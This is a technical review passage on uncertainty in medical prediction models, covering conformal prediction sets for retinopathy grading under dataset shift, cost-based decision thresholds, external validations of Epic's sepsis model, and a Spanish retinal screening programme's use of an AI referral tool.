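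Across five outside datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.803, and the F1 score averaged over the five grades rose from 0.359 to 0.421. Most of this gain came from averaging over copies and adjusting for grade frequencies, which alone gave 0.797 and 0.407, without weakening any features. Sabarish G and Parashar did not report calibration error. Their method often makes predictions more confident, so its probabilities could be less reliable at a new site even though its grades are more accurate.

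## Giving a set of possible grades instead of one answer

A recalibrated grading model still gives only the most likely grade, even when another grade is almost as likely. Conformal prediction replaces this single answer with a prediction set, which lists every plausible grade. It makes the sets just large enough that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the true grade. The method works with any trained model and needs only the model's outputs and some labelled cases from outside the training data.

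### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a grade fits a photograph. The simplest is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the grade.
2. Run the model on n labelled photographs from outside the training data, and compute the score of each photograph's true grade.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. This score is the cut-off.
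4. For a new photograph, compute the score of every grade and return all the grades that score at or below the cut-off.

Hasan and colleagues set their cut-offs with 366 APTOS photographs. For a 90% target, 367 × 0.9 is 330.3, so the cut-off is the 331st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.82. Each grade's score is 1 minus its probability, so a photograph with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4 has scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.95. Its set is {2, 3} because only those grades score 0.82 or less. The exact grade is uncertain, but both grades lead to referral.

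The guarantee comes from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 366, the score of its true grade is equally likely to take any of the 367 places in the combined ranking. It lands in one of the first 331 places with a probability of 331/367, or 90.2%, and in those cases the set contains the true grade. In general,

$$P\bigl(\text{true grade is in the set}\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

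This argument requires exchangeability, which means that each of the 367 photographs was equally likely to be the new one. Random samples from one population meet this condition, but it usually fails when the new photograph comes from another camera or clinic.

The argument holds even for a poor model. A model that ignored the photograph and gave every patient the grade frequencies of the APTOS training data would produce the 90% set {0, 1, 2, 4} for everyone, because those four grades make up 94.7% of the photographs and no three grades reach 90%. These sets would meet the target, but they would be nearly useless and would never include severe disease (grade 3). *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that every model tested on retinal data reached its target coverage, and that more accurate models tended to give smaller sets.

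The same example shows that the guarantee holds on average over patients, but not necessarily for any one grade. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, note that a guarantee for each individual patient is generally impossible unless the sets are trivially wide. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With a single sample of 366 photographs, the true coverage will usually be between about 87% and 93%.

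### What happened on IDRiD and Messidor-2

Hasan and colleagues tested whether prediction sets calibrated on APTOS keep their coverage on another dataset, IDRiD. They trained two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, five times each on APTOS, then computed prediction sets for 366 other APTOS photographs and 455 IDRiD photographs. They used no IDRiD photographs for training or calibration. Severe disease makes up about 5% of the APTOS training data and 18% of IDRiD.

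They compared four scores. LAC is 1 minus the grade's probability, as in the example. APS ranks the grades from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the grade in question. RAPS does the same but adds a penalty that discourages long sets. The ordinal score starts from the most likely grade and adds the more likely neighbouring grade at each step, so its sets never skip a grade. The table shows the results for a 90% target.

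| Network and score | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage of severe disease, IDRiD | Grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, LAC | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0, APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0, RAPS | 91.7% | 66.9% | 33.3% | 1.48 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |
| ResNet-50, LAC | 91.7% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 1.66 |
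| ResNet-50, APS | 95.4% | 81.4% | 63.6% | 2.34 |
| ResNet-50, RAPS | 92.9% | 72.3% | 52.6% | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50, ordinal | 95.8% | 85.8% | 88.3% | 2.47 |

Every combination met the target on APTOS and missed it on IDRiD. The worst was EfficientNet-B0 with LAC, whose sets left out the true grade for about 59 of the 84 photographs of severe disease. Some of those patients would still be referred, because a set such as {2} also leads to referral. Coverage counts that error the same as a set of {0}, which would not lead to one. Coverage for the other four grades together was also below the target, at about 74% by calculation from the table.

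A higher target did not solve the problem. With APS and a 95% target, ResNet-50's sets included the correct grade for 90.7% of the IDRiD photographs overall, but for only 75.0% of those with severe disease.

The team repeated the experiment with a third network, a vision transformer, and added the Messidor-2 dataset. At the 90% target, APS coverage fell from 92.0% on APTOS to 63.2% on Messidor-2, where ordinal coverage was 67.6%. Raising the target to 95% increased coverage on Messidor-2 to 71.4% for APS and 74.1% for the ordinal method. Coverage varied between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 18 percentage points, so the ordinal method's small advantage on Messidor-2 is weak evidence of a real difference.

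The expected calibration error (ECE) did not reflect this failure. The transformer's ECE was 0.150 on APTOS, 0.076 on IDRiD and 0.137 on Messidor-2, so by that measure the network was better calibrated on the photographs where its prediction sets failed. A site that plans to use prediction sets has to measure coverage directly for each grade.

Coverage can fall much further when the data differ more. In Eniolade's kidney-disease study, all five models had coverage below 30% on the MIMIC patients, against a target of 90%.

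### Why sets of adjacent grades did better

Suppose a network gives grades 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.05. Without the random adjustment used in the published version, the APS scores are 0.40 for grade 1, 0.75 for grade 3 and 0.90 for grade 2. A cut-off of 0.80 gives the set {1, 3}, which is hard to interpret because the disease passes through grade 2 on its way from 1 to 3. The ordinal method adds grade 2 before grade 3, so it might return {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}, depending on its own cut-off, but never {1, 3}. On IDRiD, about 14% of the APS sets from EfficientNet-B0 had such a gap at the 90% target.

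The gain over APS came almost entirely from severe disease (grade 3). For EfficientNet-B0, coverage of severe disease rose from 43.1% to 71.0%, while coverage of the other grades together stayed at about 77% to 78%. Severe disease benefits because it lies between moderate disease (grade 2) and proliferative disease (grade 4). An unbroken set that contains grades 2 and 4 must also contain grade 3, even when the network gives it a low probability. Proliferative disease is at the end of the scale and gained nothing (68.8% against 70.6% with APS).

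The ordinal method's sets were longer, by 0.22 grades on average for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.13 for ResNet-50. But length alone does not explain the gain, because the ordinal method with a 90% target covered severe disease more often than APS did with a 95% target (88.3% against 75.0% for ResNet-50), with shorter sets (2.47 grades against 2.89). Its overall coverage was lower, at 85.8% against 90.7%.

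With a 95% target, ordinal sets from ResNet-50 covered 94.5% of severe disease on IDRiD and averaged 3.03 grades. A set of three adjacent grades can be {0, 1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3, 4}, and only {2, 3, 4} is enough to decide whether to refer the patient. The ordinal score is a sensible default for retinopathy, but it doesn't adapt to the new site, and how well it covers severe disease depends partly on where that grade falls on the scale.

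### Calibrating on local photographs

The most dependable remedy is to set the cut-off with labelled photographs from the new site, which makes the calibration cases and future patients exchangeable again. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested this in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* by training a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and applying it to slides from two others. Coverage fell below the target at the new clinics, and recalibrating on 1,000 of their images brought it back. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports the same for blood cells. After calibration on 1,000 outside images, coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target.

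A clinic can start with fewer photographs, because the 200 random local ones that help to identify a prevalence shift can also set a cut-off. True coverage will then usually be between about 86% and 94%. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, used only 16 labelled images per class, which would be 80 photographs for five grades. Their models were pretrained on medical images and text, and their nine tasks included retinopathy grading. Average coverage was 89.4% for a 90% target, but the sets averaged four labels. The models chose the right class only about half the time, and local calibration can't make an inaccurate model's sets short.

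Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that using the same few images both to improve the model and to set the cut-off lowers coverage. A model fits the images it has learned from better than it fits new ones, so the scores for those images are too low, which makes the cut-off too low. The researchers instead adapted the model to the calibration and test images together, without using any image's individual label, and then set the cut-off. This reduced the average set from 4.00 to 3.30 labels at about the same coverage. A clinic with enough labelled photographs can use separate groups for retraining and calibration.

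### Reweighting the old photographs

A site without local labels can try to reweight the old calibration photographs to match its new patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each old photograph by how common such inputs are at the new site divided by how common they were at the old one. The cut-off is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the photographs.

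Suppose 20% of the old photographs are blurred and 80% are sharp, while the new clinic has half of each. A blurred photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a sharp one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If blurred photographs have higher scores, the cut-off rises and the sets get longer. The weights also make the sample less informative, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that coverage then varies more from one sample to the next. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

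$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With these weights, 366 photographs are worth about 234.

This method needs only unlabelled photographs from the new site, but it relies on two assumptions set out in *KMM-CP* (2026). The change must be a covariate shift, so the method does not cover a site whose graders are stricter, and the new photographs must fall within the range of the old ones. If every new photograph comes from a camera that is absent from the calibration data, weighting cannot correct for the change. The site also has to estimate the weights, which is much harder for whole photographs than for a division into sharp and blurred.

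Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight by grade instead. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same algorithm for covariate shift and prevalence shift, which it calls label shift, and changes only the weights. If a model moved from APTOS to IDRiD, each photograph graded severe would count 3.5 times and each photograph without disease 0.58 times. A site that doesn't know its grade frequencies can estimate them from the model's outputs on unlabelled photographs. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on wine-quality data, estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than the true weights.

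IDRiD also differs from APTOS in its camera and field of view, so this correction might not be enough. A change of scanner can also make the estimated frequencies wrong, as it did in the tissue-slide experiment on prevalence correction.

Another option without labels is to calibrate on the model's own predictions as if they were the true grades. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, point out that the simple version almost never returns more than one label, so its coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. Their improved version gives random labels to the images the model is unsure about, which raises the cut-off. On badly corrupted everyday images in ten classes, coverage rose from 30% with the old calibration to 78%, close to the 80% target, but the average set had 4.8 labels. Their analysis assumes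 the class frequencies stay the same.

### Setting a separate cut-off for each grade

Class-wise calibration sets the cut-off for each grade using only photographs of that grade, so each grade has its own 90% guarantee. These guarantees still hold under a pure prevalence shift, without any weights, for the same reason that sensitivity stays the same.

The difficulty is that rare grades have few cases. A sample of 366 APTOS photographs contains only about 19 with severe disease, and 19 is the minimum needed for a 95% target. The cut-off is then the highest of the 19 scores. With even one fewer, no finite cut-off is high enough, so every set has to include severe disease.

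Class-wise cut-offs from the old site also fail if severe disease looks different at the new one. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports class-wise calibration for skin photographs with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 90.4% on images from the original source but 84.2% on images from another device, even though the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels.

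Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, found that the benefit of class-wise calibration depends heavily on the kind of shift. On artificially corrupted everyday images, it raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%. When they applied a model for recognising human actions to a dataset recorded with a different sensor, coverage of the worst class stayed near zero.

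They also prove that no method can solve this in general without local labels. For example, two clinics could have identical photographs, but graders at the first call a certain pattern of bleeding severe while graders at the second call it moderate. A method that uses only the photographs must return the same sets at both clinics. If it includes "severe" often enough for the first clinic, its sets are larger than necessary at the second.

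They propose labelling photographs at the new site and setting a cautious cut-off for each grade, so that all the grades meet the target together with 95% confidence. For five grades and a 90% target, their formula requires at least 51 labelled photographs of each grade for every cut-off to be finite. Messidor-2 has too few photographs of proliferative disease, and the IDRiD photographs in Hasan and colleagues' test include only 22 of mild disease, so neither collection would be large enough. With just two classes, referable or not, the minimum falls to 42 of each. At Messidor-2's prevalence, labelling about 160 random photographs would produce 42 referable ones on average.

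Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use local labels to find where the model fails. They train a small audit model on part of the labelled sample to predict whether the original model is right, using inputs such as the original model's confidence and the image's distance from the training data. They use the rest of the sample to set the cut-off. The average guarantee holds at the new site, and the sets should be longer for patients whose predictions are likely to be wrong.

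They tested this on tissue images, 90% from the original hospital and 10% from a new one, with 200 to 2,000 labels. Every method reached 90% coverage on average. Ordinary conformal prediction covered less than 90% of the images where the original model was unreliable, and the audit raised coverage on those images with sets of similar length. The audit model needs enough examples of failure to learn from, so the method is less suitable for a site with very few labels.

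| Remedy | Local data needed | What must stay the same as at the old site |
|---|---|---|
| Local calibration | About 200 labelled photographs or more | Nothing |
| Weighting by a density ratio | Unlabelled photographs | The link from photograph to grade; new photographs within the old range |
| Label-shift weighting | Unlabelled photographs or known grade frequencies | The appearance of each grade |
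| Class-wise calibration on old data | None | The appearance of each grade |
| Class-wise calibration on local data | In the strict version, at least 51 labelled photographs per grade | Nothing |
| Audit model | Hundreds of labelled photographs | Nothing |

"Nothing" applies only to differences between the two sites. If the new site later changes its camera or graders, it has to calibrate again.

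### Would a set help a clinician?

Supporters of conformal prediction value its guarantee because it holds even when the model's probabilities are poor. A 90% set therefore has a fixed meaning for a clinic, unlike an entropy of 0.7 bits. In the retinal benchmark by Jebeli and colleagues, which took calibration and test photographs from the same pool, coverage was between 86% and 95% for a 90% target across three diseases and every model. *A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* (2024) argues that sets let doctors rule out many diagnoses and send the patient promptly to the right specialist. In all three tasks in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), human participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of a fixed length, though not always faster than with no help.

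Mehrtens and colleagues object that the guarantee fails under the changes hospitals are most likely to meet. In their tests, changing only the share of tumour images broke it. Even without any shift, their sets for seven skin conditions met the overall target by covering harmless moles too often and every other condition, including melanoma, too rarely. They also question whether a clinic with 1,000 new labels should use them for calibration or to improve the model.

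Entropy and ensembles also get worse at a new site, and they never guaranteed coverage, so conformal prediction's loss of coverage there is a weak reason to prefer them. The danger specific to conformal prediction is that staff may keep believing the 90% figure after coverage has dropped. The objection about labels is stronger, but a site needs some labelled photographs to test the model anyway, and a few hundred of them can also be used to set a cut-off.

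The critics' doubts about usefulness are harder to answer. A set doesn't show which of its grades is most likely, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no well-defined best way for a decision maker to use one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with several experts' labels for the same image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) offers a partial answer by favouring sets whose diagnoses call for similar action. A retinal version would rank {2, 3}, where both grades mean referral, above {1, 2}, where only grade 2 does.

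For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to refer a patient or whether a patient will die in hospital, a set can contain only one answer, both or neither, so it conveys little information. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful in this case. Mehrtens and colleagues show that very different sets can meet the same coverage guarantee. A model could reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of patients only the correct answer, 10% only the wrong one and 10% both. It could also do so by giving 90% of patients both answers and the other 10% only the wrong one.

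If a programme automates only the patients whose set contains a single answer and sends the rest to a clinician, the error rate among the automated decisions can be higher than the coverage suggests. A set with both answers always counts as correct, so all the errors fall among the single answers. If half the patients get both answers and coverage is exactly 90%, one in five automated decisions is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend using labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold above which the model's accuracy meets a target with high probability. This can need many more labels. On their tumour images, 10,000 calibration images allowed higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did.

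## Acting on the output: alerts, referrals and harm

A prediction affects a patient only when someone acts on it. Most hospitals and screening programmes set a threshold, and the software alerts a nurse or refers the patient if the patient's score is above it. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and it works as intended only if the predicted probabilities near it are right.

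### From a probability to a decision

Let F be the harm of acting on a patient who doesn't have the disease, such as a needless appointment or course of antibiotics. Let M be the harm of failing to act on a patient who does. If the patient's probability of disease is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)F<pM,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

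If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. The 50% cut-off that many classifiers use by default makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how an existing threshold weighs the two errors. A threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so the traditional 20% threshold for treating heart risk implies that a missed case is four times as bad. A hospital that has never discussed this weighting can use the calculation to check whether it agrees with its own threshold.

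The formula for the threshold doesn't include prevalence, so the threshold stays the same when a disease becomes rarer. Calibrated probabilities fall, and fewer patients cross it. A site that can't correct the probabilities for the new prevalence has to move the threshold instead. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose comparing models by their average cost over the range of prevalences a site expects. They object that accuracy treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad.

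Developers often choose the cut-off with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of π, this means counting one missed case as equal to (1 − π)/π false alarms, a ratio that few people would choose deliberately. For sepsis, which occurs in 2.9% of hospital visits, one missed case counts as much as about 33 false alarms. For referable retinopathy in the APTOS photographs, where prevalence is 40.6%, it counts as much as only about 1.5, although a patient whose case is missed can lose their sight.

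### How wrong probabilities change treatment

In the worked example on recalibration, a model gave 400 patients a 40% risk of death when their real risk was 16.8%. Suppose a hospital offers a treatment to everyone above 20%, which implies that it considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm. All 400 patients would be offered the treatment, though only 67 would die without it and 333 would not. If F is the harm from one false alarm, treating them all causes 333F of harm, while treating none causes 67 × 4F, or 268F. The overstated risks therefore lead the hospital to treat 400 patients who, by its own standard, should not get the treatment.

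With a threshold of 10%, the same wrong probabilities cause no harm, because the patients' real and predicted risks are both above 10% and the hospital treats them either way. Flores and colleagues point out that a model can support the best decision as long as it puts patients on the correct side of the threshold. But a site needs good calibration over a wider range if it is unsure of its prevalence, or if its thresholds vary because treatment is riskier for some patients than for others.

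Understated risks cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk when their real risk is 15%, and the threshold for treatment is 10%. Nobody gets treatment, and 150 patients have the outcome. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed case does nine times as much, the total harm is 1,350F, compared with 850F for treating everyone. The retinal network that Sheng and colleagues tested on French photographs made this kind of mistake.

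A model that overstates risk can lead doctors to treat far more people. NICE Framingham, for example, would select almost twice as many men for treatment as QRISK2. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) found that most newer heart-risk models also tended to overestimate men's risk. SCORE2 slightly overestimated it under two definitions of heart disease and underestimated it under a third, especially in people over 60. The same model can therefore lead to too much treatment or too little, depending on which events doctors are trying to prevent.

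Some patients act on a predicted probability without any threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering fertility treatment, who may go through treatment with false hope if a model overstates their chance of having a baby.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health-record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that calculates a score every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

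The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 of the university's hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63 when it excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. It also missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

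The gap came mainly from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It also took the time of a clinician's first response, such as ordering antibiotics, as the onset of sepsis. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they don't always do. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, in which case an alert would give the doctor no new information.

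*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later found the same timing problem in Houston. The study tested the model at Epic's recommended alert threshold on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in 2023. The model flagged 2,253 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis at some point, but the median warning time was zero minutes, and only 550 of those flagged developed sepsis within six hours after the alert.

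### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. At each site, they found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases and measured the model's performance there. The flagged visits per 1,000 and the share of all sepsis cases caught are calculated from their results.

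| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged visits per 1,000 | About 190 | About 150 | About 80 | About 50 |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
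| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version beat the original at every site. In the same patients, the original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The new version did nearly as well when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

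The last two rows of the table make the results look worse. Following Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total. A hospital that runs blood counts faster would exclude fewer cases, regardless of the model's quality.

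The differences in AUC may also come partly from the mix of patients. The median visit lasted 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 0.9 days at Michigan and 1.25 in Oregon. Many short emergency visits are easy to rank as low-risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. A locally trained copy of the new version had an AUC of 0.89 across all 198,494 visits there, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

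### What a borrowed threshold would do

If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would catch fewer than the 60% of sepsis cases it caught in the test, because some patients with sepsis score between 14 and 36. If half of the patients it now flags correctly scored in that range, it would catch 30% of cases and miss about 12 more per 1,000 visits. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but with many more false alarms. The study doesn't report results for these swaps, so each hospital has to measure the effect on its own data.

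Even after local tuning, no single conversion from score to risk would work at Emory, MetroHealth and Michigan, and the scores are not percentages. At Emory, 25% of the visits that reached a score of 37 involved sepsis, but at least 37% would have if the scores were calibrated percentages. At MetroHealth, 20% of the visits that reached 35 involved sepsis. At Michigan, 13% of those that reached 14 did, close to what a calibrated percentage would give.

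Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. After dividing the scores by 100, they report an ECE of 0.05, which is larger than the average risk of sepsis per visit (2.9%). In their hospitals, a score of 9 gave the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. That threshold caught 82.4% of the cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients for each case found.

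The results also depend on the definition of sepsis. The score's AUC at Mass General Brigham was 0.89 for the definition used in training, 0.94 for the one behind US hospital quality reports and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that copies a threshold from a published study should therefore check how the study defined sepsis and which patients it included.

### How many alerts staff would see

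The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether one counts patients or individual scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways for 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. They used the new version of Epic's sepsis model without local tuning, at the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation.

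| | By patient | By individual score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Flags that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per correct one | 6 | 24 |

The analysis by patient compares the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began with the highest score over the whole stay for patients without sepsis. This favours the model because it ignores early false alarms in patients who developed sepsis days later. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had less time to trigger an alert. The analysis by score tests whether each hour's score predicts sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse sees.

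The locally tuned copies did better on this kind of test. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but staff would still need to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. That falls to four to eight if sepsis at any time during the stay counts. The whole-stay figures matter if an alert puts the patient on a watch list, and the 12-hour figures matter if it calls a doctor to the bedside.

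After an alert, hospitals often silence further alerts about the same patient for several hours. At the four health systems, an eight-hour silence would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left would still have been false. In the Boston study, it lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, because an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. The lower figure probably understates the value of the alerts, since a nurse who has just checked a patient may watch them more closely even without another alert. A hospital could allow a new alert during the silence if the score rises sharply, though it would need to test this.

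### Retinal screening in northern Spain

In retinal screening, an alert becomes a referral to an eye specialist. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024) describes a public programme at the University Hospital of Navarre that screened nearly 8,000 people in 2023. A nurse takes the photographs, and one of four trained general practitioners (GPs) decides whether to refer the patient. An ophthalmologist then reviews the referred photographs and decides who needs an in-person examination.

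The hospital considered six commercial products but found that none fully suited its patients, cameras and way of taking photographs. Performance was also a concern, and Pinto and colleagues cite a comparison of seven algorithms in clinical use whose sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%. The hospital had its own tool built, NaIA-RD, and since July 2020 the GPs have seen its recommendation before they look at the photographs.

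The tool recommends referral if it finds more than mild disease or if the central photograph is too poor to grade. The share of patients with ungradable photographs rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. Over the same years, the share with probable disease stayed between about 12% and 17%. The total referral rate fell from 35% in 2021 to 18% in 2023, mostly because fewer patients had ungradable photographs.

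A calculation of the effect on specialists at a clinic of 1,000 patients assumes that 10% of the patients with gradable photographs have referable disease. It also assumes that the tool catches 91.6% of the patients with referable disease and clears 95.2% of the others, as it did in a test against three ophthalmologists. That test measured accuracy on single eyes, so the figures for whole patients are approximate.

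| Ungradable photographs | Referred as ungradable | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Missed disease | Total referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 | 85 | 40 | 8 | 195 |
| 12% | 120 | 81 | 38 | 7 | 239 |
| 21% | 210 | 72 | 34 | 7 | 316 |

If a specialist spends five minutes on each referral, the specialist's workload rises from about 16 hours to 26 as photographs get worse. Halving the needless referrals would save less than two hours. A clinic with too many referrals should therefore look at its photography before it raises the model's threshold, because a higher threshold would miss more disease and would not reduce the number of ungradable photographs. One way to get better photographs is to use drops that widen the pupil, as England's national programme always does.

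### How the doctors responded

After the launch, the GPs agreed with the tool more often. Their kappa with its recommendations rose from 0.20 in 2019, when the GPs could not see the recommendations, to 0.48 in 2023. Agreement clearly increased for three of the four GPs, while the fourth left in 2021 after grading few patients. The study had no comparison group, and image quality and the number of patients each GP graded also changed over these years, so the tool may not explain the whole increase.

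The doctors accepted almost all of the tool's recommendations not to refer, but differed greatly on its recommendations to refer. The last three columns of the table are per 1,000 patients graded between 2020 and 2023.

| Doctor | Referral recommendations accepted | Patients referred | Examined in person | Referred but not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP 1 | 23% | 63 | 38 | 25 |
| GP 2 | 61% | 167 | 88 | 79 |
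| GP 3 | 87% | 292 | 133 | 159 |
| GP 4 | 29% | 117 | 61 | 56 |

The GPs graded random patients from the same population, so GP 1's patients should have needed about as many examinations as GP 3's. Per 1,000 patients, GP 3 referred 229 more people than GP 1, and the ophthalmologists examined 95 more. That is about 2.4 extra referrals for each extra examination, which seems reasonable if the examinations were necessary.

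An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier decisions reviewed 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 in which the tool had recommended referral but a GP had graded the disease as mild. The ophthalmologist judged that 306 (93%) should have gone to a specialist, so in these cases the doctors' distrust of the tool did more harm than its false alarms.

Pinto and colleagues also found that the GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients in 2022–2023 than in 2018–2019, while the share of screened patients who got an in-person examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. The ophthalmologists therefore spent less of their time on people who didn't need them. But the study did not measure whether anyone's sight was saved.

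### What the displayed number means

The number that the Spanish doctors see is not a probability. Pinto and colleagues first calibrated the tool, which lowered its calibration error for retinopathy from 0.017 to 0.006. They then worried that doctors would find it odd to refer a patient with a 10% probability of disease, even if 10% was the threshold. So they stretched the scale to make the threshold always read 0.5. With a threshold of t, a probability of p becomes

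$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\left(1+\dfrac{p-t}{1-t}\right) & \text{if } p>t\\[2ex] 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{t} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With t at 10%, a real risk of 5% appears as 0.25, a risk of 20% as 0.56 and a risk of 55% as 0.75. The order of the patients and every recommendation stay the same. But a doctor who reads 0.56 as a 56% risk of disease would overestimate the risk by 36 percentage points, so the display loses the benefit of the calibration.

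The tool also computes a score of this kind for image quality and shows the higher of the two. A high number can therefore mean either probable disease or a bad photograph, though the tool reduces the confusion by giving the reason for each referral. A clearer display might show the calibrated risk beside the threshold, for example "20%, refer above 10%", with image quality on a separate line. The Spanish study did not compare displays, so it can't show how the rescaled number affected the doctors.

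The tool circles suspected lesions on a photograph only when it recommends referral for retinopathy, because earlier research had found that such highlighting can make graders more accurate and more confident, but also slower.

### Choosing who should decide

Referring cases based on the model's uncertainty ignores whether the clinician would do any better. Learned deferral tries to fix this by estimating, for each case, how likely the model and the clinician each are to be wrong and how much harm their errors would cause. It sends the case to the clinician only if the expected reduction in harm justifies the clinician's time.

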